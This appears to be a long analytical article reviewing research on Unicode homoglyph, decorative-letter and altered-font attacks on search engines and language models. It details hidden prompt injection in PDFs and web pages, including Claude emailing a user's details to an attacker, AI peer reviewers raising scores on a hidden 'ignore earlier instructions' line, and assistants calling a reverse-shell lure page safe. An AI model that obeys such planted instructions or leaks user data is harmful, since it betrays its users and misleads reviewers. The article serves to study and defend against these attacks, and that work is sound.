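If an ordinary search returns ten results and the altered search returns only three of them, the disruption is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Nine homoglyphs in a question caused 77% disruption on Google and 88% on Bing. Smaller changes generally caused less disruption because a search engine could still match the other words.

The fraudster could also use the technique only to hide text. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues suggest that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its financial reports so that stock analysts' search tools would miss it. The analysts could still read the passage, but only if they opened the report and came across it.

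### Chatbots that search the web

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues also gave the article titles to two chatbots that could search the web, Google's Bard and Bing's chatbot, which used GPT-4. They started a new conversation for each title. The figures below show how the replies changed when a title was altered.

| Measure | Bing chatbot | Bard |
|---|---|---|
| Different sources, with homoglyphs | 93% | 100% |
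| Different sources, with invisible characters | 18–27% | 23–37% |
| Lower similarity of the answer, with homoglyphs | 85% | 88% |
| Lower similarity of the answer, with invisible characters | 30–36% | 52–61% |

The similarity score counts short runs of letters that two answers share, so it can't show whether an answer is wrong. A chatbot that replied "I don't recognise this word" would score about as badly as one that confidently described the wrong subject, though the first reply would do much less harm.

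The test was also harder than reading "bank" with one altered letter, because every letter was substituted and a title gives a chatbot few other words to guess from. We can't infer from these 2023 results how a current chatbot would handle a single homoglyph in a long question.

### Newer models and decorative letters

Many newer models recognise common homoglyphs. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) altered course questions while keeping them readable, and found that popular models could often identify a look-alike and restore the original character. But they failed on some that people read easily, such as a variant of "7" that Gemini didn't recognise.

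The researchers picked out such characters by asking the models about them directly. This usefully tests whether a model can identify a character, but it may exaggerate how often the model would misread one in a sentence. In "a week has 7 days", for example, the model could infer the number from the other words.

Social media users have made a related problem common by decorating their names and posts with bold, italic, circled, squared and other Unicode letters where a website offers no choice of fonts. Unicode includes these letters for mathematics and other special purposes. They look different from ordinary letters, but readers usually have no trouble with the words.

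In *Style Attack Disguise*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well software handles decorated words. They used two measures to choose which words to decorate. The first was how much the sentence's meaning changed when a word was removed, as measured by a separate language model. The second was how many tokens the decorated word produced for each token in the original. In the example above, "bаnk" would score 3 ÷ 1 = 3 on the second measure.

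They then tried two strategies. The light one started with one decorated word and added more until the model's answer changed, up to a limit of 25 attempts. The strong one decorated every word and allowed only one attempt.

When three open language models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B) classified the feeling in a sentence, the light version changed the answer in 88% to 99% of cases. The strong version changed the answer less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a fully decorated sentence may make the trick easier for a model to detect, so that it recovers the original words.

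The difference in attempts could be another reason, since a strategy allowed up to 25 attempts has more chances to find a weak spot than one allowed a single attempt. The researchers would need to give both strategies the same number of attempts to separate the two explanations.

(These are also small models, with seven or eight billion adjustable values, and much larger ones run the leading assistants.)

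Translation services had more trouble with fully decorated text. Zhang and colleagues used BLEU, which scores a translation by the words and phrases it shares with a human one. The strong version lowered scores by 86% to 96% on Google, Baidu and Alibaba. Some of this loss may be less serious than it sounds, because decorated words copied into the translation don't raise the score, even though a reader may still understand them.

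Some decorative text uses regional indicators, special letters that Unicode pairs to make flags. "C" and "A" together, for example, make the flag of Canada. When the researchers wrote "cat" with these letters and asked the image generator Qwen-Image to draw one, it produced pictures related to flags. CosyVoice, a speech program, badly distorted the decorated word and some of the words around it.

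In *TinyAttack*, Mamta, Grecu and Cocarascu tested language models with five decorative styles, which they argue earlier research had overlooked in favour of homoglyphs and invisible characters.

### Why normalisation fixes only some letters

Unicode normalisation can convert many decorative letters back to ordinary ones before a model or search engine processes them. It has four standard forms. Two convert only between equivalent ways of storing the same character, such as the two for "ä". *Data interference* explains that the other two also convert characters that have the same basic meaning but look different. NFKC, one of these broader forms, is common in software that compares text.

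| Character | Code point | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Bold mathematical "a" | U+1D41A | a |
| Circled "a" | U+24D0 | a |
| Regional indicator "A" | U+1F1E6 | No change |
| Cyrillic "а" | U+0430 | No change |

Unicode defines the bold letter as a styled "a", so NFKC normalization can convert it to a plain "a". The Cyrillic look-alike is a separate letter, so NFKC leaves it unchanged.

The Cyrillic capital "В" looks like the Latin "B", but its lowercase form is "в", not "b". If normalisation replaced the Cyrillic capital with the Latin one, a program that later converted a Russian name to lowercase would misspell it.

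Zhang and colleagues didn't try NFKC, which would have undone some of the decoration in their tests but not the regional indicators. The only defence they tried was asking the model to rewrite the text before classifying it, which reduced the number of successful attacks but didn't eliminate them.

Normalisation can also remove a difference that affects meaning. NFKC turns the small raised "2" in "10²" into an ordinary digit, which leaves "102". A program that prepares a maths paper for a language model this way could change the paper's results.

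### Replacing the look-alikes

In a text known to be English, a program can replace Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, using the same table as the skeleton test for domain names. This turns "bаnk" into "bank", but it damages real Cyrillic words, such as the Russian "сор" (litter), which would become "cop".

Boucher suggests looking at one word at a time. People often put a Russian word in an English sentence, but they rarely mix Cyrillic and Latin letters within a word. The program could therefore leave the Russian word "сор" alone and change only words that mix the two alphabets. In "bаnk", three of the four letters are Latin, so it would replace the Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a".

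Like the browsers' rule in 2017, this one misses words made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes, such as Zheng's copy of "apple". It also misses look-alikes within the same alphabet, such as a small "l" and a capital "I".

In *The Lies Characters Tell*, Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu try to avoid fixed tables of look-alikes, because Unicode keeps adding characters that could serve as substitutes. In one of their methods, a program replaces each non-Latin character with a marker and asks a language model to "fill in the blank". For example, "bаnk" with a Cyrillic "а" would become "b_nk", and the model would have to use the rest of the sentence to choose between "bank" and "bunk".

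A short query might not contain enough other words to decide. The method also requires text in the Latin alphabet, since a Russian sentence would consist almost entirely of blanks.

### What OCR loses

A program can also avoid relying on the stored character codes by rendering the text as an image and reading it with OCR. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher and colleagues tested this on the sentences from their translation experiment, 500 altered with each method. OCR stopped all the attacks that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used homoglyphs.

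It also lowered the BLEU scores of unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR sometimes misread them. The drop could be larger on ordinary web pages, since the researchers trained the OCR on the same font they used to draw the text, and web pages use thousands of fonts.

OCR can also erase the evidence that somebody changed the text. If it reads "bаnk" as "bank", the language model gets the right word, but the output no longer contains the Cyrillic letter. An analyst who suspects that a company disguised part of its financial report would find nothing unusual in an OCR copy. The same is true after a program replaces the look-alikes, unless it records what it changed. Keeping the original text beside the cleaned copy lets a person find the changes by comparing the two.

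A recorded homoglyph may also be accidental. On a standard Russian keyboard, the Cyrillic "с" is on the same key as the Latin "c". Someone who switches between languages can easily type the wrong one and won't see the mistake because the letters look the same.

OCR output also depends on which language the program is set to read. A picture of the Russian word "сор" may be identical to a picture of "cop", so a program set to read English will return the English word. In a document with both languages, the program has to choose based on the surrounding text, which may not help with a name or a product code.

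A search engine can do less harm because it doesn't need to choose one spelling. It can keep the original word unchanged in its index and add a second entry with the look-alikes replaced. A search for "bank" would then also find "bаnk" with a Cyrillic "а", and someone who pasted the fraudster's version of a drug's name would also see the ordinary pages about it. Some searches for "cop" would bring up Russian pages about litter, because the Russian word "сор" looks the same, but the search engine could rank exact matches first.

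## Altered fonts that hide instructions from people: tests on web pages, PDFs and AI peer reviewers

The group that studied PDFs in 2017 has since used altered fonts to hide instructions to AI models under harmless text. Xiong and colleagues tried it in 2025 on chatbots that read web pages and documents, and Li and colleagues tried it in 2026 on models that review scientific papers.

### A baseball story with a hidden message

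The 2025 study first tested whether a model would pass hidden content on to its user. In one example, a user uploads what looks like a news article about baseball and asks for a summary, and the model writes a normal one. When the user asks for more detail, the model switches to one-sided political opinions because the file contains an instruction the user can't see.

Xiong and colleagues used two kinds of hidden instruction. One steered the model towards a company's slogan and the other towards a political view.

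| Hidden instruction | Success in PDFs | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 70.00% | 46.67% |
| Political view | 63.33% | 20.00% |

They suggest that models guard more strictly against political manipulation, but the evidence is thin. All four rates are multiples of 1/30, so each may come from 30 trials. The PDF results would then be 21 and 19 successes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a separate comparison of six models, the political instruction worked slightly more often than the slogan on GPT-4.1 (80% against 76.67%).

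The gap between PDFs and web pages is harder to explain by chance, at least for the political instruction, where it would be 19 successes for PDFs and 6 for web pages. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gap to the HTML markup around a web page's text. Another possible reason is that a browsing tool may give the model only part of a page, while an uploaded PDF is more likely to arrive whole.

Instructions near the top of a document worked best. The slogan succeeded 40% of the time at the top, 30% in the middle and 20% at the bottom. The rates for the political instruction were 30%, 30% and 10%. The round numbers suggest there may have been only ten trials for each position. If so, a difference of ten points is a single success.

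Repeating the instruction seemed to matter more. One copy succeeded 10% of the time, and more copies raised the rate to as much as 50%. Both figures are below the 70% in the main test, which must have used more favourable settings, so the 70% doesn't measure the risk from one hidden sentence in an otherwise ordinary PDF.

### Sending a user's details to a stranger

In the second test, Xiong and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a tool that sends email from a Gmail account. They used the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic released in late 2024 that lets models use outside tools. In each chat, the user first mentioned something personal, for example by asking about the origin of the name "Max", and then uploaded a document with a hidden instruction to email that information to an attacker.

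Some instructions asked for this directly, while others gave an innocent reason, such as keeping a backup for the user. The researchers ran 60 chats for each combination, all with invented data.

| Information | Sensitivity | Direct instruction | Direct, after an earlier email request | Indirect instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Low | 50.00% | 75.00% | 91.67% |
| Age | Low | 66.67% | 96.67% | 100% |
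| Phone number | Medium | 43.33% | 70.00% | 90.00% |
| Location | Medium | 30.00% | 63.33% | 86.67% |
| Social Security number | High | 0% | Mostly refused | 20% |
| Credit card number | High | 0% | Mostly refused | 30% |

Claude leaked less as the information became more sensitive, and its refusals suggest why. When it declined to send a Social Security number, it wrote, "I understand your request, but I need to prioritize security and privacy". The user hadn't asked it to send the number. Claude objected to the kind of data and apparently didn't notice that the instruction came from the document. This safeguard would do little to protect a name or an age, which raises no such objection.

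In some chats where the user had earlier asked for a genuine email, Claude left out the sensitive numbers but wrote to the attacker anyway.

The test assumed that Claude could send emails without the user approving each one. If users had to approve each email and could see the recipient, they might notice a strange address, however well the document hid the instruction.

### What the regression supports

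Xiong and colleagues also ran a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a leak while the others stay the same. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3. Their results give this formula:

log(odds of a leak) = 0.196 − 1.331*s* + 0.516*e* + 0.120*w*

Here *s* is 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high sensitivity, *e* is 1 if the user had earlier asked Claude to send an email, and *w* is 1 if the hidden instruction was indirect. For a direct instruction with no earlier email request, the formula gives a 55% chance of a leak at low sensitivity, 24% at medium and 8% at high.

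Only sensitivity had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.0001). A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the factor made no difference. The p-value was 0.180 for an earlier email request and 0.755 for indirect wording. These results conflict with the study's written conclusions that the design of the hidden instruction was "decisive" and that earlier requests "significantly altered" Claude's response.

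The regression also fits poorly with the rates in the table. For names, indirect wording raised the odds of a leak elevenfold, from 1 to 11. In the regression, it multiplies the odds by only 1.13, and the upper end of the 95% range is 2.4. If the chats with indirect wording also included an earlier email request, the fair comparison would be with odds of 3, but even then the increase would be nearly fourfold.

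The regression's margins of error are also surprisingly wide. Sixty chats for each combination should add up to more than 1,000, but margins this wide would normally come from about 100 to 150 chats. The paper doesn't give the number of chats in the regression, so the mismatch could be an error or the result of analyzing a smaller set. Of the three factors, only sensitivity has clear support from both the table and the regression.

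### High marks without a hidden line

Conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers hand the job to an AI model. This gives authors a motive to hide instructions in their papers. Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they already used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

To test whether a hidden request for praise works, researchers also need a review of the same paper without it. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small trial with two papers that a conference had rejected. The researchers added a hidden request for a positive review to both papers and gave each one to GPT-4o five times. The average scores were 8.7 and 8 out of 10, but the researchers couldn't attribute them to the hidden request, because GPT-4o had already praised the papers without it.

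Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, made this comparison on a larger scale, with an altered font. They took 1,441 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences that publish many of their reviews. Human reviewers had given the papers an average score of 5.70. GPT-5-mini gave the unaltered papers an average of 6.86, and 7.21 when they contained a hidden instruction to be positive and mention no negatives. The instruction therefore added 0.35 points to a score that was already 1.16 points above the human average.

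Changing the reviewer's own instructions had a larger effect. GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to half of the ICLR papers when it had sample papers as a guide to each score, and to 66% without the samples. When the researchers told it to be as critical as possible, it gave an 8 to 7%.

### One line in 898 papers

Li and colleagues extended the test to 12 models from five companies. They used 898 papers, about 300 each from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every paper in its original form and again with a hidden one-line command at the top to ignore earlier instructions and write only a positive review.

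The researchers then looked at the papers that a model had first scored below 8 out of 10. They report that Gemini-3-Flash raised the scores of 75.95% of these papers and gave 70.89% of them an 8 or more. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 9.50% and 1.78%.

The overall Gemini-3-Flash figures may contain a copying mistake. Both are higher than the figures for any of the three conferences, which is impossible for an overall rate. Across the three conferences, between 73.3% and 74.3% of papers got a higher score, and between 62.6% and 69.4% reached 8. The two published figures match those for an older model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on the ICLR 2023 papers (76.0% and 70.9% after rounding). The correction would be small, since about three quarters of the scores rose either way.

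Li and colleagues describe a score of 8 as acceptance level, but they told the models that 6 was the threshold for acceptance at ICLR and that 8 meant "Strong Accept". A paper that moved from 6 to 8, the next score up on the ICLR scale, was therefore already good enough to accept. The results don't show how many papers the hidden line moved from rejection to acceptance.

The models also started with different sets of low-scoring papers. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% of the NeurIPS papers below 8, compared with 44.3% for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama raised the score of every NeurIPS paper it had scored below 8, but there were only about 20 of them.

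### Changes that could happen anyway

A model can score the same paper differently on a second reading. The researchers made the models' answers as repeatable as they could, but warned that commercial services might still vary. They don't report a second review of the unaltered papers, so ordinary variation could explain some of GPT-5.4's 9.50%, though it is much less likely to explain three quarters of Gemini's scores.

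The lack of a repeat matters more for another of their measures, how often the second review listed fewer weaknesses. They treated a drop as a sign of softer criticism. The number of weaknesses fell for 29.5% to 34.3% of the low-scoring papers with GPT-5.4 and 37.5% to 41.1% with Claude-Haiku-4.5, depending on the conference.

But the models had instructions to list three to five weaknesses in each review. If a model picked 3, 4 or 5 at random each time, the second number would be lower in three of the nine equally likely pairs (4 then 3, 5 then 3, and 5 then 4). That is 33%, even if the hidden line had no effect. A real model wouldn't choose its numbers at random, but this shows that rates of 30% to 40% aren't good evidence of softer reviews. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate of 48.62% is better evidence.

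### Where the line goes and what it asks for

Li and colleagues used the ICLR 2023 papers to test how the position, number and wording of the hidden lines affected Gemini-3-Flash. The percentages are consistent with a set of 79 low-scoring papers.

| Position of the line | Score rose | Score reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 73.4% | 67.1% |
| A quarter of the way down | 58.2% | 50.6% |
| Middle | 58.2% | 48.1% |
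| Bottom | 91.1% | 87.3% |

The bottom worked best here, although it worked worst in the chatbot test a year earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that position only slightly affected GPT-5-mini's scores. The share of papers it scored 8 was 62.7% with the line on the first page, 59.2% with it in the middle and 61.1% with it on the last page. The best place for a hidden line seems to depend on the model and perhaps on how the software arranges the paper and the reviewer's instructions. A conference that checked only first pages would miss the most effective position in the 2026 test.

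Repeating the hidden line didn't help in either study of peer review. On Gemini-3-Flash, one copy raised 58.2% of the scores and nine copies raised 50.6%. In the chatbot test, however, extra copies had appeared to make a large difference.

The wording of the hidden line mattered more. Asking for a score of 10 raised every score, while asking the model not to highlight negatives raised 36.7% of scores. Asking only for a positive review raised 84.8% of scores, compared with 73.4% when the line also told the model to ignore previous instructions. That familiar phrase may have made Gemini more likely to recognize the line as an attack, though the difference is only nine papers out of 79.

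The hidden instruction that raised every score didn't noticeably shorten the lists of weaknesses, which shrank in only 27.8% of the reviews. A human reviewer who read the criticisms as well as the score might notice that they didn't match a 10.

### How the PDFs reached the models

Li and colleagues don't say whether they sent the models PDF files or text they had already extracted from the PDFs. The models' instructions referred to an "uploaded" paper. The researchers' programs called the models over the internet, using services run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for those companies' own models and by Together AI for Llama and Qwen.

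The results could depend on whether a model received pictures of the pages as well as their text, because only the pictures would show that people see a copyright notice instead of the instruction. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B accept only text, so they can't have received pictures, but some of the other models might have.

Some of the differences between companies could therefore come from how their services handle PDFs. GPT-5.4 may be better at ignoring instructions in a document, or it may have received an image of the page that made this instruction look wrong. Sending every model the same extracted text would distinguish between the two explanations.

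### What the font adds

The 2026 study compared papers with and without a hidden instruction, but it can't isolate the effect of hiding the instruction because the researchers never tested the same instruction in ordinary print. The chatbot study also lacks this control. A test of the font itself would need three versions of each document: one without the instruction, one with it in ordinary print, and one with it hidden by the font.

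| Version | A person reads | The file stores |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The paper | The paper |
| Instruction in plain sight | The paper and the instruction | The paper and the instruction |
| Instruction under an altered font | The paper and a copyright notice | The paper and the instruction |

A model that receives only the stored text gets the same words in the last two versions, so its reviews of them should differ only by chance. A larger difference would mean the model had received information about the page's appearance. The control would therefore also help show in what form the models received the PDFs.

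Without that comparison, neither study supports the idea that an altered font makes a model more likely to follow instructions. The abstract of the 2025 study could give that impression, because it says that instructions "with injected malicious font can bypass LLM safety mechanisms". But the indirect instructions that got Claude to send out credit card numbers might have worked just as well in plainly visible text.

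Older methods of hiding text can also be very effective. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) examines a simpler one, white text on a white background. Li and colleagues report that the study found hidden text could push acceptance scores to nearly 100% in susceptible models. The tests used different papers and models, so the two sets of results don't show which method works better.

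Because the font disguises the instruction, a reviewer can read the whole PDF before giving it to a model and find nothing wrong. The reviewer can discover the instruction by pasting the line elsewhere, using a screen reader, or searching the PDF for "positive review" and finding that the match is displayed as a copyright notice.

### Why a text filter is not enough

A conference could search the extracted text of every submission for suspicious instructions, but finding one would not show that anyone had hidden it. *PhantomLint* prints many such instructions visibly because it is a paper about them, and a text filter would flag it along with papers that hide them.

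In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) explain that converting a PDF to text discards the fonts, positions and drawing settings that could show how an author hid something. They made 29,322 test PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a program that looks for malicious instructions in text, missed many of these when it had only the extracted text. A detector that also used the PDF's structure did much better, but the hiding methods they describe don't include remapped fonts, so it may not work as well on those.

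PhantomLint's detector combines a text filter with a look at the page:

1. It searches the stored text for passages that resemble known instructions to AI models.
2. It draws the part of the page where each passage appears.
3. It runs OCR on the drawing.
4. It reports suspicious words that are in the stored text but not in the picture.

If the picture shows "copyright information" but the file contains different text, the fourth step should detect the mismatch. The detector raised false alarms on about 0.092% of documents, partly because it ignores mismatches that don't involve a suspicious passage.

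The detector's main weakness is its first step, which searches for wording identical or similar to a standard list of ten phrases, such as requests for a positive review. A polite request to back up some numbers by email might not resemble any of them, in which case the detector would never check the page.

### Whether newer models are easier to fool

Xiong and colleagues concluded in 2025 that newer models were more vulnerable to hidden instructions. Of the six models they compared, GPT-4.1 was the one attacks succeeded against most often, while the success rates against the older Claude-3-Haiku and Claude-3-Sonnet were 50% and 39.47%. They suggested that a better grasp of language might make a model more likely to follow hidden instructions. But the two older models came from Anthropic and the newer one from OpenAI, so the gap could be due to the companies' training methods rather than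 the models' age.

In later work by the same group, however, OpenAI's newer model followed hidden instructions less often than its older one. When Zhu and colleagues hid a request for a perfect score, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 to 30% of papers, compared with nearly 57% for GPT-4o-mini. When the hidden line asked for only one weakness, GPT-5-mini complied 30% of the time and GPT-4o-mini up to 81%.

The 2026 results cover more companies. The table below gives the share of low-scoring papers whose scores rose. It leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which had too few such papers for a useful comparison.

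| Model | Version from | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 55.0% | 59.2% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 22.1% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | June 2025 | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
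| Gemini-3-Flash | December 2025 | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 44.8% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |

OpenAI's newer models were generally much harder to influence than its older ones. Google's models showed little improvement over 11 months, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the newest model in the test, was among the easiest to influence. The newer Qwen model was easier to influence than the older one, but it is also far smaller, with about 9 billion parameters instead of 235 billion.

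Newer models were not consistently more or less vulnerable than older ones in these results. The company that made a model was a better guide to its vulnerability than its age. The model, the hidden line and the rating scale were the same for ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, so they don't explain the large drop for GPT-4o-mini between the two. The researchers report that papers from the later conference were generally more resistant, but they don't explain why.

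### What the conferences forbid

ICLR's organisers introduced policies on the use of AI for their 2026 conference. They consider it a form of collusion if a paper contains a hidden prompt that results in a positive AI-written review. They give white text on a white background as an example of the usual method, but the rule applies to hidden prompts in general, so it would also cover those hidden with an altered font.

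Li and colleagues describe the policy as classifying hidden instructions as research misconduct, but the rule on collusion is narrower. Read literally, it applies only when the hidden prompt works. That could be hard to prove, since GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini gave generous scores to papers with no hidden prompt. The organisers would need to know which model the reviewer had used and how that model rates the paper without the hidden prompt.

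ICML, another machine-learning conference, avoids this problem. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection, whether or not it succeeds.

In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), ICML rejected the defence that a hidden prompt harms only reviewers who are already breaking the rules by using AI. It compared hiding such a prompt to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. The statement did allow hidden prompts meant to detect AI-written reviews.

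ICML's organisers then used such prompts themselves. A team led by Shah put them in every paper submitted for 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. A detection prompt can tell the model to include an unusual phrase in its review, which the organisers can search for. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because they were linked to 398 reviewers who had agreed to rules on AI use and then broken them. These reviewers had their own work under review at the same conference.

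Shah calls the method "viable and feasible". Atito told The Transmitter that hidden prompts were a "poor mechanism" which might remove some problematic submissions but wouldn't solve the larger problems of peer review. The method also depends on models following instructions hidden in papers, the same weakness that dishonest authors exploit. A model that ignored every instruction in a paper would be safe from a hidden request for praise, but it would also ignore the organisers' prompt, making a reviewer who used it harder to catch.

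## The December 2025 test of eleven AI assistants on a page with a disguised command

LayerX's December 2025 test used a font to hide an instruction from machines, whereas the peer-review experiments used fonts to hide one from people. The company built a web page with a dangerous instruction that only people could read, then asked eleven AI assistants whether the page was safe, and all eleven missed the danger. LayerX published the results on 17 March 2026, according to Mynavi News' *フォント改ざんでAI検出を回避、主要ツールがすべて失敗* (2026).

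### Fan fiction and a green message

The page looked like a fan site for BioShock, a video game set in an underwater city called Rapture. It had instructions in large green letters for finding an "easter egg", a hidden extra, by entering a command in the terminal, the program for typing commands to a computer. The instructions began with "Would you kindly", a phrase the game's hero cannot disobey. The command would have opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a stranger control the visitor's computer remotely.

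The file was mostly BioShock fan fiction in plain English, plus a short block of letters and digits that looked like encoded data. All the text on the page used one altered font.

| Part of the page | In the file | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | A readable story | One pixel high, in the colour of the background |
| Short block | Gibberish | The green instructions |

The font also scrambled the fan fiction, so visitors who found the tiny text and enlarged it would still see nonsense.

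Like the bank phishing kit of 2018, LayerX's page used the font for all the decoding and worked with scripts turned off. But the bank kit gave a filter only gibberish, which could arouse suspicion, while LayerX's page gave the assistants a long, harmless story to judge.

### Why the answer was reassuring

In LayerX's scenario, a visitor asks an assistant whether the easter egg instructions are safe to follow. The assistant fetches the HTML, reads the fan fiction, treats the block as noise and replies that the page is safe. LayerX says that in many cases the assistants also encouraged the visitor to follow the instructions.

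An assistant that works only from HTML couldn't have seen the command, because that required rendering the page or decoding the font. It could still have avoided calling the page safe by replying that part of the page was unreadable and that it couldn't judge the rest without that part.

The visitor's question also contained a clue, because it mentioned instructions but the readable part of the file was a story. An assistant that looked for the instructions and didn't find them had good reason to say so.

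LayerX calls the font a simple substitution cipher. If each letter had only one substitute, counting letters could break it, as with the bank kit, even though LayerX writes that nobody could decode the block without the font. The message contained about 105 letters besides the command, and in theory roughly 30 letters of English are enough to leave only one sensible solution. An assistant might not recover the command's digits and punctuation this way, but the words "open your terminal" would be enough of a warning.

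In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, a PDF algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that readers couldn't see but software could extract. Both assistants recognised that the document was peculiar but solved the sixth problem anyway. The quiz used invisible text rather than an altered font, and an extra algebra problem is harmless. But the result suggests that better detection alone might not have fixed the answers about LayerX's page.

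### How strong the evidence is

The eleven assistants were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Dia, Fellou, Gemini, Genspark, Grok, Leo, Perplexity and Sigma. LayerX's summary claims that a font can compromise "every AI system in the market", but a footnote limits the test to assistants that don't fully render a page, so the results can't support a claim about systems that fully render pages.

LayerX used one page and doesn't say how many times it asked each assistant about it. If it asked each one once, and each had a one-in-ten chance of noticing the trick, the chance that all eleven would miss it is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. With a one-in-four chance of noticing, it is about 4%. Even a single round of questions would therefore be fair evidence that these assistants rarely noticed the trick, but not that they never did. LayerX adds that prompts written to help the assistants detect the problem also failed.

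The report doesn't include results for the same page in an ordinary font. Most of the assistants would probably have recognised such a well-known attack in plain text, but without that comparison we can't tell how much the font contributed. A page with a harmless unreadable block would also have been useful, because an assistant that warned about every such block would pass LayerX's test but annoy users with false alarms.

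LayerX also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells browser security software, and a finding that AI assistants miss what a browser displays helps to sell such software. Akamai (2026) announced in May that it would buy LayerX for about $205 million, and has since completed the purchase.

Still, LayerX published the page's address, so other people could try it. In the replies LayerX published, no developer disputed that the trick works, and Perplexity called it a known limitation. The basic finding is therefore more reliable than one company's undocumented trials would normally be.

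### What the developers replied

LayerX says it contacted all the affected companies. Its table of replies covers seven of them and leaves out the makers of Fellou, Genspark, Leo and Sigma.

| Developer | Reported | Closed | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 16 December 2025 | No date given | Accepted the report on 17 December and opened a case |
| Google | 16 December 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Accepted it as high priority, then closed it as "overly reliant on social engineering" |
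| Anthropic | 16 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Social engineering and problems with the content of a model's responses are out of scope |
| OpenAI | 16 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | The report "lacks the required impact", and such issues are out of scope |
| xAI | 16 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | Problems with models are out of scope and should go to another address |
| Perplexity | 14 December 2025 | 17 December 2025 | A known limitation of language models, in an attack that relies on social engineering |
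| Dia | 14 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Prompt injection is in scope only if it causes specific harm, by automatically leaking data or acting without the user's permission |

Social engineering means tricking a person into doing something harmful, rather than breaking into a system. Here the visitor would have to type the command.

"Out of scope" means that a report falls outside the rules of a company's programme for handling security flaws, which often offers rewards. A company can exclude a problem from its programme and still want to fix it. xAI, for example, told LayerX where to send reports about its models. LayerX doesn't say whether it followed this up.

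Google changed its mind after six weeks. It explained that it couldn't find a scenario in which the trick significantly harmed users, and it invited LayerX to send one. LayerX suggests that a fix may have required too much effort, but this is a guess.

Microsoft's response is less clear than LayerX's summary implies. LayerX says Microsoft was the only company to have "fully addressed" the problem, but its table records only that Microsoft accepted the report and opened a case. LayerX also says Microsoft asked for the full 90 days before publication. That period ended on 16 March, the day before the report came out. SC Media's *Novel font-rendering attack prevents AI assistants from detecting illicit code* says, more cautiously, that Microsoft had moved to fix the problem. Akamai's later copy of the report, Paz's *Poisoned Typeface*, repeats the claim that Microsoft fully addressed it.

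There appears to be no public account of what Microsoft changed, and no published retest of Copilot or the other ten assistants as of December 2026. Some may have improved since the test without an announcement.

### Whether the assistants were at fault

The developers have a reasonable case. The assistant doesn't run the command, leak any data or give the attacker access to an account. The same page could fool someone who had never used an AI assistant. The visitor also has to ignore the obvious danger of typing commands from a stranger's website into a terminal. No assistant can guarantee that a web page is harmless, and a security programme that accepted a report for every wrong answer from a language model would have little time for other problems.

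LayerX's best reply is that the visitor was suspicious enough to ask for advice. Many attacks of this kind already succeed without an assistant's help. In a common type called ClickFix, a website persuades people to infect their own computers, for example by pasting in a command that supposedly fixes a fault. A second opinion is one of the few things that might stop them, and an assistant that gives its approval makes the attacker more credible. LayerX also points out that companies use assistants to summarise web pages and look for threats, so a wrong answer could mislead their security staff.

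The developers have the better argument about the missing command, because drawing every page takes more computation than reading its HTML, and an assistant that only summarises recipes may not need to do it. LayerX is more convincing about the reassurance. Calling the trick social engineering doesn't excuse an assistant that a user has asked to check for it. The assistant could also easily admit that it had read only the page's stored text.

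### LayerX's recommendations

LayerX mainly proposes comparing a page's stored text with the text displayed on the page. It also recommends some checks that take less work, some of which would have worked better than others on its own test page.

An assistant could look for hidden text, such as letters smaller than five pixels or in the same colour as the background. LayerX's fan fiction met both conditions, so this check could have caught it without rendering the page. The check would also raise false alarms, because LayerX's list includes text positioned off the screen, which honest websites often use to give extra information to blind visitors. An attacker could also avoid the check by leaving the harmless story visible.

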